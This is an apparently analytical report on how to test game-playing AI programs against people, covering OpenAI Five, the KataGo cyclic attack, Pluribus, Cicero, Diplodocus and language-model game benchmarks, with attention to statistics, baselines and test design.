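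OpenAI Five lost 42 of its 7,257 games, the first after 459 games and a little over six hours into the trial, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the winners of that game as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and also mentions allegations of cheating.

Berner and colleagues count 29 winning teams, and GamesBeat reports 115 winning players. Twenty-nine teams of five would need 145 different players, so some people apparently won with more than one line-up. GamesBeat gives the winners' average rating as 6,500, which is very high. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, 58% of players were rated below 3,000 in 2017.

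One team beat OpenAI Five ten games in a row, while the other teams together won less than 1% of their games. At that rate, a streak of ten would have been practically impossible, so the team had almost certainly found a method. According to ONE Esports, the players avoided group fights with OpenAI Five and attacked its buildings along separate paths. They killed its computer-controlled soldiers before the soldiers could reach the players' base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no soldiers are nearby. They also escaped using invisibility, which the program handled badly, and bought items suited to destroying its main building quickly.

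The method does not seem to have spread far. Players discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, but the other 28 winning teams won only 32 games between them. OpenAI's Greg Brockman concluded that nobody had found an easy exploit like those that work against hand-programmed opponents, which is a fair description of the four days. Irpan was right that somebody would find a winning method, but most teams apparently could not copy it.

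Four days is a short time for a method to spread, however. During the trial, the OpenAI researcher Jonathan Raiman said the team planned to publish recordings of the games after it ended, in an answer that his colleague nadipity posted on Reddit. OpenAI was closing public access at that point, so nobody could use the recordings to practise against the model. KataGo, by contrast, had been available since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it. Yet the researchers who published the cyclic attack in 2022 knew of nobody who had used it before then.

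### Rules that help or prevent an exploit

The number of games matters because most ideas for beating a strong program fail. Suppose one idea in 1,000 works and a player tries a new one in every game. The chance of finding a working idea is about 2% in 20 games, the length of Niemeijer's match against a version of Ataraxos that did not adapt. It is 23% in the 256 games that Mithraaaa played against the Generals.io program, and over 99.9% in the 7,257 games of OpenAI's trial. Real players don't try ideas at random, and they need more games to practise what they find, but a short match is still a poor test of exploitability, even with an excellent human player.

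Access to the program can matter more than the number of official games. Someone with a private copy can repeat a position many times or have another program search for weaknesses. Training the cyclic attacker took the equivalent of six years on one graphics processor and involved far more experimentation than a person could manage. Pelrine needed only records of the attacker's games to learn the exploit. Keeping a program private is only a partial defence, because an exploit found in one program may work against another. Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

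Pay also affects how people look for an exploit. Niemeijer's bonus for each win gave him a reason to try hard, but also to avoid strange ideas that would probably lose. A prize for the first person to win, say, eight games out of ten would give players more reason to experiment. Organisers could also leave practice games unscored.

The organisers must also decide whether the program may change between games. If it stays fixed, a player who finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly. If the developers can change the program, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, the player may need a new exploit each time.

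Keeping the program fixed and allowing updates are both reasonable rules, but they test different things. A fixed program is the right subject for a claim about a particular model. If a company would normally update the program after a failure, a test that allows updates is more realistic. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and they suggest defences that update the program while an opponent is still learning to beat it. In their nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A program that changes quickly might therefore be hard to exploit in practice even if every version has a weakness.

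### Whether an exploitable program is superhuman

Some people think a program with a known exploit isn't superhuman. A forum post that Tseng and colleagues cite argues in its title that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong people can beat the strongest ones. Go players can make any legal move, and finding the opponent's weakness is part of the game. If Pelrine played KataGo in a tournament under ordinary rules, his wins would count.

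Others reply that people have weaknesses too. Researchers can't freeze a champion's habits, erase the champion's memory after every game and train an opponent through millions of attempts. If they could, the opponent might well find a way to win that looks as strange as the cyclic attack. On this argument, KataGo seems more fragile than Shin partly because researchers can search it more thoroughly for weaknesses.

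This is a good reason not to assume that human champions are unexploitable, but it is a weaker defence of KataGo, because the cyclic attack depends on a mistake that amateurs avoid. Tseng and colleagues make this one of their standards, and call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a losing blunder that a person would not commit. KataGo fails this test even though people may have many hidden weaknesses of their own. People can also correct such a mistake quickly. A short explanation can teach a novice to defend a ring, while KataGo still lost to new forms of the attack after its developers added thousands of examples to its training.

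A program with an exploitable weakness can still be strong otherwise. Professionals usually lose to KataGo, and Shin's wins in 2026 do not appear to have involved the cyclic attack. The most accurate claim is that KataGo is superhuman against people who play ordinary Go but, at least in the versions tested, exploitable by people who know the attack. A developer who wants to call a program superhuman without that qualification needs evidence from games against opponents who have seriously tried to exploit it.

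### A trial that would settle it

To test whether people can learn to beat the model, organisers could keep one version of the program unchanged and give strong players private copies for several months. They would allow computer assistance during preparation but not in the final games, and offer a substantial prize for a reliable way to win. Anyone who thought they had found one would play a set number of new games under normal conditions.

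If ten finalists each played 20 games, the organisers should require more than the 15 wins that would be significant for one player. If every finalist were exactly as strong as the program, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one of them won 15 or more games by luck. Requiring 17 wins lowers this to about 1%. The organisers could then publish the winning method and recruit ordinary club players to try it, to see whether others can learn it. After the program is fixed, they could run the trial again and compare how much time and computing it took to find the next exploit.

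Testing the objection about human weaknesses requires a comparison with people. Ten challengers could study the past games of both the program and a professional of similar strength, then play each the same number of times. If the challengers' results improved much more against the program, the program would be more exploitable than the professional at that level of effort. If the program were far stronger than any professional, the organisers could first reduce its search until the two were evenly matched, but the result would apply only to the weakened version.

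If nobody finds an exploit, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people looked. A failed search by dozens of well-paid experts with private copies of the model would be much better evidence than a champion's loss in a 20-game match. It still wouldn't prove that no exploit exists, because the cyclic attack went unused through about three years of public play. Organisers should therefore report how many people searched, how many hours they spent and how much computing they used, along with the final score.

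## Games with several human players

In a game with two sides, a program's score depends on its own play, its opponent's play and luck. With three or more players, it also depends on how the others treat one another. Two rivals may join forces against the program, or they may attack each other and let it win. Before treating the score as evidence of skill, researchers need to know what an average player would have scored in the same position, and whether the others singled the program out.

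### Chance baselines

When n equally good players compete for a single win, each wins 1/n of the games on average. A program that wins 25% of its games is doing badly in a two-player game but well in a seven-player game, where an equal share is 14.3%.

Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers on the eve of the First World War, has seven players. They compete for 34 regions called supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Most games end without an outright winner, and tournaments then often divide the points according to the squares of the players' holdings:

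score of player i = C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²)

Here C is a player's number of centres. If the players hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the leader scores 100/238, or 42%, with 29% of the centres. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so equally skilled players average 14.3%.

When one program plays six people and the seven scores add up to 100%, the program's score determines the people's average. If the program averages 25%, the people must average 12.5%. The program has then scored twice the people's average, but only 1.75 times an equal share of one-seventh. The equal share is the better comparison because it doesn't fall when the program does well. In poker, the players' winnings and losses cancel out, so the baseline is zero.

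### Seats, names and line-ups

An equal share is a fair baseline only if the seats are equally good. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games of Diplomacy between copies of one program. Copies that played France finished with about 2.8 more supply centres than copies that played Russia, and an equal share is just under five. A program that got France too often would therefore look stronger than it was. Organisers can prevent this by rotating the seats or drawing them at random.

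Rotation doesn't help if the others know which player is the program. Suppose four equal players each win 25% of their games. The fourth player's share might fall to 10% if the other three always attack it first, or rise to 40% if they leave it alone and fight each other, even if it plays the same way throughout. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, hid the program's identity for this reason. At the start of a game, players have little reason to prefer one target to another, so attacking the program is an easy plan to settle on. However, anonymity also prevents experienced players from using what they know of each other's style to decide whom to trust, as they normally would.

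Even when seats are fair and names are hidden, a player's score depends on who the other players are. A balanced two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) uses the Lemonade Stand Game to show why this guarantee fails with more players. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. On a clock face, three players are ideally placed at 12, 4 and 8, at 1, 5 and 9, or at 3, 7 and 11. But if each player follows a different one of these arrangements and they pick 12, 5 and 11, the players at 11 and 12 end up side by side, and the player at 5 does best without having chosen more skilfully.

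Bakhtin and colleagues note that two equally well-trained Diplomacy programs can each look very weak among copies of the other, because they have learned incompatible ways of playing together. Researchers can vary the other players to see whether a program still does well, and use ratings to adjust for the strength of the opponents it faced.

### Pluribus in two kinds of company

Pluribus learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself, and it did not adapt to its opponents during play. Brown and Sandholm tested one copy against five professionals, then five copies against one professional. Every professional had won more than $1 million playing poker. The researchers used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on the results.

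| | One copy, five professionals | One professional, five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Professionals taking part | 13 | 2 |
| Margin in the program's favour, in big blinds per 100 hands | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Standard error | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| One-sided p | 0.028 | 0.014 |

In the first test, the professionals took turns over 12 days and drew their seats at random each day. They kept the same aliases throughout, so they could learn each other's habits without knowing who was who. The researchers did not hide which player was Pluribus, but they told the professionals not to collude. Each professional was paid between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on overall results, so nobody earned extra for beating the program in particular.

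Facebook AI, which helped build Pluribus, said that poker professionals considered the result a decisive victory. The margin was large by professional standards, but a 95% interval for it runs from just below zero to nearly 10 big blinds per 100 hands, so the evidence is weaker than "decisive" suggests. Statistically, it is about as strong as the evidence for the disputed human lead over Claudico in 2015.

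A profit also doesn't show that Pluribus was the best player at the table, since it could have come mostly from weaker players. Brown and Sandholm list each professional's result after a milder correction for luck, and five of the 13 did better than Pluribus's 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. One of them, who played 9,121 of the 10,000 hands, won 14.2 per 100, with a standard error of 8.6. The researchers warn that these figures are too noisy to support conclusions about any individual.

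The winnings at a table sum to zero, so the same figures also imply that Pluribus lost about 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a typical error of about 8. This doesn't contradict the AIVAT estimate, which is unbiased and much more precise. But the claim that Pluribus won the first test depends heavily on the AIVAT correction.

The two professionals in the second test were Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson. The researchers reduced the effect of luck by replaying every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the person's place and subtracting the copy's result from the person's. A copy playing among copies must break even in the long run, so anything it won or lost in the replays came from luck. Elias finished 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands behind (standard error 2.2) and Ferguson 2.5 behind (standard error 2.0), and only Elias's loss is significant by itself.

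The second test shows more directly whether people can profit from playing against Pluribus, because all their opponents were copies of it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary games, where nobody faces five identical players. The copies could not deliberately work together, since the program had no information about who its opponents were, but copies of a program can sometimes help each other by accident.

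### Solly at Liar's Poker

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) built and tested Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game that Wall Street traders used to play with the serial numbers on dollar bills. In their reduced version for three players, each player holds three digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns either bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s", or challenging the last bid. If everyone else challenges, the bidder may raise the bid once or have the digits counted. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and loses one unit to each if it is wrong.

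In a preliminary trial, Solly played two copies of OpenAI's language model o3. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, while Solly lost 3 and the other copy lost 12. The copies bid according to the digits they held and treated other players' bids as truthful, so the copy sitting just before Solly could learn much about the other copy's hand. These shared habits changed all three players' results, although the copies had made no agreement.

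Solly also played 100 three-player hands against pairs of people who had played Liar's Poker for high stakes on Wall Street. It won 54% of them, compared with an average of about 49% across all three players. The average is above a third because both challengers win when a bid fails, and judging from the reported results, bids succeeded only slightly more than half the time.

Money is the easier measure because its baseline is zero. Solly won 17 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 15 (p = 0.27, two-sided) and a 95% interval from a loss of about 12 units to a gain of about 46. Dewey and colleagues conclude that Solly plays at an elite human level, which is plausible, but the test could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. If Solly's true advantage is 17 units, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 480 hands. People might also improve against Solly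 with practice, since a program trained only to exploit it won about 25 units per 100 hands against two copies of it.

### Diplodocus and Diplomacy without talk

In one form of Diplomacy, players can communicate only through their moves, for example by ordering an army to support a neighbour's attack. Bakhtin and colleagues held a 200-game tournament of this form with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The participants knew that one player in each game was a program, but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour so that nobody could earn more by secretly teaming up.

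Two of the programs were versions of Diplodocus, which learned through self-play with a penalty for straying from human habits. Roughly, it valued a plan as

expected score − λ × distance from human play

The program mostly imitates people when λ is large and plays mainly for points when λ is small. Diplodocus modelled the other players with a range of values of λ but used a small one for its own moves, so it could predict fairly human behaviour from them while choosing stronger moves itself. The other two programs were DORA, which had learned from self-play alone, and BRBot, which had learned to do well against an imitation of human play.

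The researchers ranked everyone with at least five games by Elo ratings, adjusted for the opponents and the country each player had been given:

| Player | Games | Average score ± standard error | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Fifth-ranked player, a person | 57 | 22% ± 3 | 5 |
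| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Diplodocus-High scored nearly twice an equal share, about three standard errors above it, so it was very probably better than the average participant. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not conclusively show that it outperforms the best human players. Its lead over the fifth-ranked player was 5 points, with a standard error of about 5. Two people averaged more than either version of Diplodocus, but one had played two games and the other one. Bakhtin and colleagues also report that a contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, which could have helped players who start fast.

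Three Diplomacy experts reviewed the programs' games without knowing which program had played in each. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. But one called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, perhaps partly because they had reviewed different games. With only seven games per program, even an expert may have trouble separating a program's skill from the circumstances it faced.

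### Cicero and Diplomacy with talk

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before they move, and they may break their promises. Meta's program Cicero combined a language model, which wrote the messages, with a planning system related to the one in Diplodocus. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it anonymously in 40 online league games against 82 people between August and October 2022 (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

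Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. Cicero's score was more than double the human average, as reported, but 1.8 times an equal share. If scores varied as much as in the Diplodocus tournament, the standard error was about 4.5 points. In that case, Cicero was very probably better than its average opponent, but by an uncertain amount.

Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Most of these ranks are imprecise because the 82 people filled 240 places in the games, about three each. Cicero also came first of 21 in a tournament within the league. That tournament ranked players by their best three games out of a maximum of six, which favours those who play more often, and only six participants played at least five games.

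The researchers did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing a program until the study was over. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in the paper's supplement that several people had tried to identify the program to attack it in earlier games where players could not talk to each other. The concealment seems to have worked, since nobody's messages during the games suggested that they had noticed, although one person later suspected that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot.

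### What Cicero won by

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how well Cicero negotiates in Diplomacy, a game famous for negotiation. They ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero won nearly all of them, even against top players, but it persuaded and deceived people less than they did each other. Some press reports had taken its earlier success as proof that it negotiated well, and one called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". The researchers had also asked players to look out for programs, and the players could reliably identify Cicero.

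To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded the moves each player planned before the negotiations. If Germany planned to move a fleet to the North Sea but moved it to Sweden after England asked it to, that counted as persuasion by England. If Germany promised to go to Sweden and then did something else, that counted as a broken commitment. The researchers trained software to extract proposals and promises from the messages. The software misread some messages, and the method also counted honest changes of plan as broken commitments.

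In the 180 games among copies of Cicero, three copies in each game could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message was worth only about 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia was worth 14 times as much. That ratio is very uncertain because messages may have had no effect, but even the top of the interval is only about a third of France's advantage over Russia.

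These games are weaker evidence about talking to people, because messages have little effect on how Cicero plays. In simulations, Brown and colleagues found that sending more messages to copies of Cicero made almost no difference. Programs that imitated people responded much more, cooperating with players who sent them many messages, apparently whatever the messages contained. Programs that sent no messages did badly among them, even with an excellent strategy. Cicero may therefore have needed to keep talking to people to win, without being especially persuasive.

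The evidence indicates that Cicero plays Diplomacy better than most people, but showing that it negotiates well would require an experiment that changes only the negotiation. Researchers could let Cicero choose the moves in every game and randomly assign either Cicero or a skilled person to write the messages. If the score were higher when the person wrote them, Cicero would be the weaker negotiator.

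### Models as teammates

Teammates share a result, so researchers can't tell from one win which player earned it. They can instead draw teams at random many times. If a program's teams win 60% of their games and one person's teams win 50%, better partners are unlikely to explain the difference, because both had partners from the same pool.

DeepMind studied capture the flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena, where each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. It matched programs and people at random, both as teammates and as opponents. The programs won more often than the people, and in a survey the human players rated them as more collaborative than human teammates. The ratings are evidence that people liked playing with the programs, but a teammate who wins a lot may seem more cooperative than one who loses.

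In hidden-role games, some players don't know who their teammates are. The five-player version of Avalon, for example, has three loyal players and two spies. The spies and one loyal player, called Merlin, know from the start who is on which side, while the other two loyal players have to work it out. The program DeepRole played Avalon online with people, and its developers reported that it did better than people both as a partner and as an opponent. The win rate a program should be compared with depends on its role. If spies usually win 60% of games, loyal players win 40%, so a program that wins 55% as a spy is below average and one that wins 45% as a loyal player is above average. A program's overall win rate could therefore rise just because it was a spy more often.

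A program that works well with copies of itself may not work well with people. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in Hanabi, a card game in which all the players work together, programs that learned only from self-play have done badly with human partners. The Hanabi results published with Ataraxos did not come from games with people, so they are weak evidence about play with human partners.

A model can also play reasonably well for itself and still be a poor helper. Romano Martinez and Roberts (2025), in *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO*, tested four language models at UNO, a game in which players race to get rid of their cards. All four did slightly better than a player who chose at random. They then put each model in a three-player game with two simple rule-following programs and no people, and told it to help one of the programs win.

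The partner won 35.0% of games when a random player took the model's seat. The largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, raised this to 35.96% over 7,000 games. The increase is just significant by the researchers' test, but that test treats the 35.0% baseline as exact. If the baseline came from 10,000 games, accounting for its sampling error raises the p-value from about 0.05 to 0.10. The researchers also tried two ways of questioning each of the four models, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance.

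Even if the increase is real, it is small, at about one percentage point. The random player won 28.6% of games. A helper that only made sure never to win would have left those wins to the other two players, and an even split would have raised the partner's win rate by about 14 points.

### One player's share of the result

The most direct way to measure a player's contribution is to replace that player and leave everything else the same. Brown and Sandholm could do this with five copies of Pluribus, because programs can replay a hand without remembering it. People would remember the hand, so researchers have to assign players to seats and groups at random and compare averages. If a program averages 27% in Diplomacy and an expert averages 22% in the same seats with similar players, replacing the expert with the program in such a group raises the average score by 5 percentage points.

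Measuring such a difference takes many games. The results of the Diplodocus tournament imply that a player's score typically varies by about 28 points from game to game. The program and the expert would each have to play about 400 games for a test at the 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage. Fifty games each are enough to show that a program is well above average, but rarely enough to show that it is better than the best human player.

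The result also depends on who the human players are. A program may score well against a mixed group mainly because it exploits beginners' mistakes faster than the experts do. Researchers can check this by running some games with experts only. They could also tell players which participant is the program in half the games, chosen at random, to measure how much its success depends on their not knowing.

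A game that mixes programs and people does not reliably predict who would win one against one. DORA played better than people in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but with six people it scored 13%, slightly less than an equal share. Testers should therefore use the kind of game they want to know about, whether that is one against one or a program among several people.

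## General-purpose language models as players

To test a language model on a game it wasn't built for, researchers have to write a *prompt* (the text that describes the game and asks for a move), decide how much of the earlier play to include, and choose what happens when the reply isn't a legal move. These choices can greatly change the result, so a win or loss reflects both the model and its set-up.

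### How much the set-up matters

In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on ten German-style board games, such as Splendor and Carcassonne. They used four *harnesses*, which are programs that run a model and manage its tools and memory. They scored each player by the share of opponents it finished ahead of, so an average player scores 50%. Across 480 three-player matches, Qwen3.8-Max averaged 70% with one harness and 58% with another. Compared with the second harness, the first raised Qwen3.8-Max's score by 42 percentage points in The Castles of Burgundy but lowered it by 33 in Ark Nova. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged about 75% with each of the two harnesses it was tested in.

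In a separate test with matched opponents, seats and starting positions, Qwen3.8-Max scored 33% at Splendor in one harness and 92% in the other. Each score comes from only six matches. The model did better in the second harness in all six pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.03, or 0.125 after correcting for the four comparisons the researchers made. In the main tournament, the gap at Splendor was 21 points. The harness probably affects this model's score, but the 59-point gap may well overstate the effect.

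ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules players must work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in a standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in one that also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. A difference this large can decide whether a model looks better or worse than people. The first run cost $26,000 and the second $19,000. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it solves unfamiliar games more efficiently than a typical tester, but a comparison with the median reveals little about how it compares with the best testers.

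Illegal moves are another problem that specialised programs rarely have. If a model has a 1% chance of proposing an illegal move each turn and forfeits when it does, it will forfeit about a third of its 40-move games. If it would win 60% of the games it completes, it wins only 40% overall. If the rules instead allow two more attempts after an illegal move, forfeits almost disappear, provided the model's errors are random. Both rules are defensible, but a report should give the number of illegal moves separately so that readers can tell poor strategy from trouble with the notation. Zhang, Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving the models a numbered list of legal actions.

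Time limits matter because many models can reason at length before answering, and longer reasoning costs more. In the board-game tournament, GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rating at Brass: Birmingham in a set-up that cost about $40 per appearance. At that price, the roughly 150 games needed to detect a true win rate of 60% would cost about $6,000, before paying any human players. This gives researchers a reason to use cheaper settings or play fewer games, and either choice can hide what a model can do.

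A language model may also have been trained on a lot of writing about a game. For chess, this probably includes openings and annotated games. Human players study these too, so this knowledge doesn't make a win unfair, but it makes the win weaker evidence of general reasoning. Organisers can reduce the advantage by changing the rules, starting from unusual positions or inventing a new game. They can then measure how far the model's results fall and compare this with the effect on people who know the original game equally well.

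### Comparison through common opponents

Researchers can compare a model with people indirectly by having both play the same opponents, usually using Elo ratings. If a model scores 64% against a program, its rating is about 100 points above the program's. If a person scores 36% against the same program, their rating is about 100 points below it. The model should then score about 76% in a direct match against the person, because it is rated 200 points higher. This estimate works reasonably well in a game like chess, where strength is mostly transitive, but it can fail badly in rock-paper-scissors.

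In the rock-paper-scissors study by Wang and colleagues, each game lasted 300 rounds. Each model played 20 games against each of 15 simple programs (bots), and the human records included 23 to 45 games per bot. Seven bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, so a player who knew the rule could win about 90% of rounds. The other eight adapted by counting patterns in the player's moves and playing whatever would beat the most likely next move. A player choosing at random would win a third of rounds against any bot.

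| Bots | How they choose a move | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four easiest fixed bots | From their own or the player's last move | Well above a third | Higher than people |
| Two medium fixed bots | From their last move and whether they won, lost or tied | About a third | Clearly above a third |
| Hardest fixed bot | As above, and from how they changed their move before | About a third | About a third |
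| Six easier adaptive bots | By predicting the player from short patterns | Mostly lower than against the fixed bots | Higher than people |
| Two hardest adaptive bots | By predicting the player from longer patterns | Below a third | Slightly above a third |

The models' overall lead therefore depends on which bots the researchers chose. It would have almost disappeared if they had used only the hardest fixed bot, and grown if they had added more bots of medium difficulty.

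The gap in overall win rate also depends on the length of the game. Against the fixed bots, the three stronger models reached their best win rate sooner than people did, but people eventually reached a similar one. Suppose, for example, that a model and a person each win a third of rounds until they find the pattern and 80% afterwards, and that the model needs 20 rounds to find it while the person needs 100. Over 300 rounds, the model would win 77% and the person 64%. Over 3,000 rounds, the model would win 80% and the person 78%. The study is therefore stronger evidence of faster learning by the models than of better eventual play.

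To investigate why, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to find short programs that predicted each player's choices. The simplest program that predicted people well tracked only how often the opponent had chosen each move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked what the opponent had chosen after each previous move, and the program for GPT 5.1 tracked what the opponent had chosen after each pair of previous moves. The researchers conclude that the stronger models represented their opponents in more detail, though they treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players think.

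A difference in conditions may explain part of this. At every turn, the models' prompt listed all the earlier rounds. People saw the moves and result after each round, along with a tally of their progress, but had to remember the rest. GPT 5.1's program needs 27 running counts, which are far easier to keep with a written record. The record alone can't explain the models' success, because GPT OSS 120B also had it and played worse as the record grew longer. Researchers could measure the record's effect by showing it to people, or by showing the models only the most recent round.

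These results have also changed quickly with new models. In a 2024 study of ten-round games cited by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, and GPT-4 did worse than people. The newer results come from models tested in late 2025, which are no longer the strongest.

### From the bots to a person

These results do not show that Gemini or GPT 5.1 would beat the same people in direct play. The fixed bots never model their opponent's thinking, but a person might. The programs that AlphaEvolve found for both people and models choose moves as if the opponent were not also predicting theirs, and a player who notices this can exploit it.

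If a person has usually played paper after rock, a model that has learned this pattern will follow the person's next rock with scissors, to beat the expected paper. A person who anticipates this can win by playing rock again. The same pattern-finding skill that helps the model against the fixed bots would then cause its losses. The better it is at finding patterns, the more reliably it will lose this way, at least until it detects that the pattern has changed.

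The adaptive bots test part of this weakness because they also predict their opponent. The stronger models did only slightly better than chance against the two hardest bots, which suggests that the models were hard to exploit but had little success exploiting those bots. People are probably less accurate than the bots at counting patterns, but they can change their approach mid-game, so either side could win a direct match between a person and a model. To find out, researchers would need many people to play the model for several hundred rounds each, with the same record of past moves available to both sides.

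### Two weaker human references

The rock-paper-scissors study at least had hundreds of human players. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Da Vinci Code*, made a similar comparison with far fewer human games. In Da Vinci Code, each player has a row of hidden tiles, sorted by number, and tries to deduce the opponent's. People, language models and a specialised program each played against the same baseline program, which made limited use of the game's history:

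| Player | Games | Wins | Win rate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human Expert (High)" | 25 | 16 | 64% ± 19 |
| Specialised program | 10,000 | 5,850 | 58.5% ± 1 |
| "Human Expert (Median)" | 20 | 10 | 50% ± 22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36 | 14 | 39% ± 16 |
| o3 | 95 | 35 | 37% ± 10 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 17 | 17% ± 7 |

The "experts" in the top row were science and engineering students who had studied the game, and those in the other human row were proficient players. The paper reports the number of games but not the number of people, so the margins of error may be too narrow. Even if they are accurate, they are too wide to show whether the specialised program is better or worse than either group. Together, the two groups won 26 of 45 games (58%). That is clearly better than GPT-4o, but their 19-point lead over DeepSeek R1 has a standard error of about 11 points and is not statistically significant.

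The set-up also makes the models' scores hard to interpret. When a model gave an invalid or illegal reply, the software placed the model's tile if the rules allowed it and otherwise made a random legal guess, so some moves were not the model's own. The prompt for Gemini also recommended picking the hidden tile with the fewest possible values and guessing the middle one. A low score could mean poor reasoning, trouble with the format, or bad advice in the prompt. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is of historical interest as a measure of language models.

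*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* takes its human reference from the published statistics of a daily online game, whose puzzles were so easy that both people and models solved nearly all of them. In the benchmark's own puzzles, Gemini 3.1 solved 96% of the easy ones, 70% of the medium ones and 29% of the hard ones. The study has no human scores for these puzzles, so it doesn't show whether people would do better or worse than 29% on the hard ones.

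The limit on links may also have helped the models. On the roughly 30% of pages with more than 50 links, the software gave the model only the 50 with the shortest routes to the target. This removed many bad choices that a person would have to reject, though the model wasn't told which of the 50 was best. When the researchers kept only the best link and filled the other places with random links, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on medium puzzles fell from 53% to 33%, while GPT-5 Mini's hardly changed. The selection could therefore partly explain why the models took shorter routes than people did.

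A better human test would use the medium and hard puzzles, give people and models the same lists of links, and count the people who give up. If the daily game's statistics leave out people who gave up, the human success rate of 98.5% is too high even for that game's players.

### Playing people directly

Direct games between people and models avoid the problem of comparing them through common opponents, but the result still depends on who takes part. In the CivMini games, for example, it depended on the three researchers and two small models that played. Online platforms can recruit more players, but their rankings may be harder to interpret than they look.

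TextArena, a platform for text-based games, ranks all its human players as one group, but a mixed group doesn't have a single playing strength. If half the members were rated 1000, the other half were rated 1800, and they played equally often, the weaker half would score 9% against a model rated 1400 and the stronger half 91%. The group would average 50% and appear to be rated 1400, although none of its members play at that level. Against a model rated 1800, the same people would average about 25%, which implies a group rating of about 1610. The human rating can therefore change with the mix of models people meet, even if nobody's play improves.

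Organisers can solve this by rating each regular player separately and reporting the spread. The group's average result still describes how the site's visitors did against a given model, but a model ranked above the group isn't necessarily better than most of its members, let alone the best.

On Google's Game Arena, models play one another, so a model's rank shows only how it compares with other models. The board-game tournament by Zhang, Li and colleagues has the same limitation, and its results show why a high rank among language models may not mean much outside that group. A search program that uses no language model averaged 45% against the language models in 60 matches, which would have put it ahead of five of the 12 combinations of model and harness. The comparison is approximate because the program faced a different mix of opponents than in the main tournament.

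To place people on such a ranking, organisers would need rated people to play several of the models, because a person may be unusually good or bad against a particular style. With 200 independent games between one person and a model of similar strength, organisers could estimate the difference in rating to within about 50 points.

Each game also needs its own precautions. In chess, organisers should fix the time per move and say whether the model can use an analysis program such as Stockfish. In poker, they need either enough hands to even out luck or a way to correct for it. In Werewolf, players argue about who is secretly an enemy and vote to remove suspects. A model's writing style may reveal that it is a machine, and other players may vote against it for that reason, just as people in mixed games of Diplomacy sometimes tried to attack the program.

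### Models that write the player

A language model can also take part by writing a program that plays for it. In LLM Skirmish (2026), models write code for a strategy game and can change it between the tournament's five rounds. The introduction describes it as odd that models can write whole software projects in one attempt yet struggle to get through an early cave in the video game Pokémon Red. Writing a program that plays well and playing well directly appear to be different abilities.

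StarSkirmish applies this idea to StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of the game AlphaStar played. Each model has an hour to write a bot in C++, and the finished bot plays without further help. The September version, described in *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), gave the models three tools to compile the code, play practice games and read summaries of those games. Ten models wrote five bots each. These 50 bots joined nine competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots, and every bot played every other bot six times. The benchmark reports each model's average over its five bots, which is a better measure than its best bot's result because the best of five attempts is partly luck.

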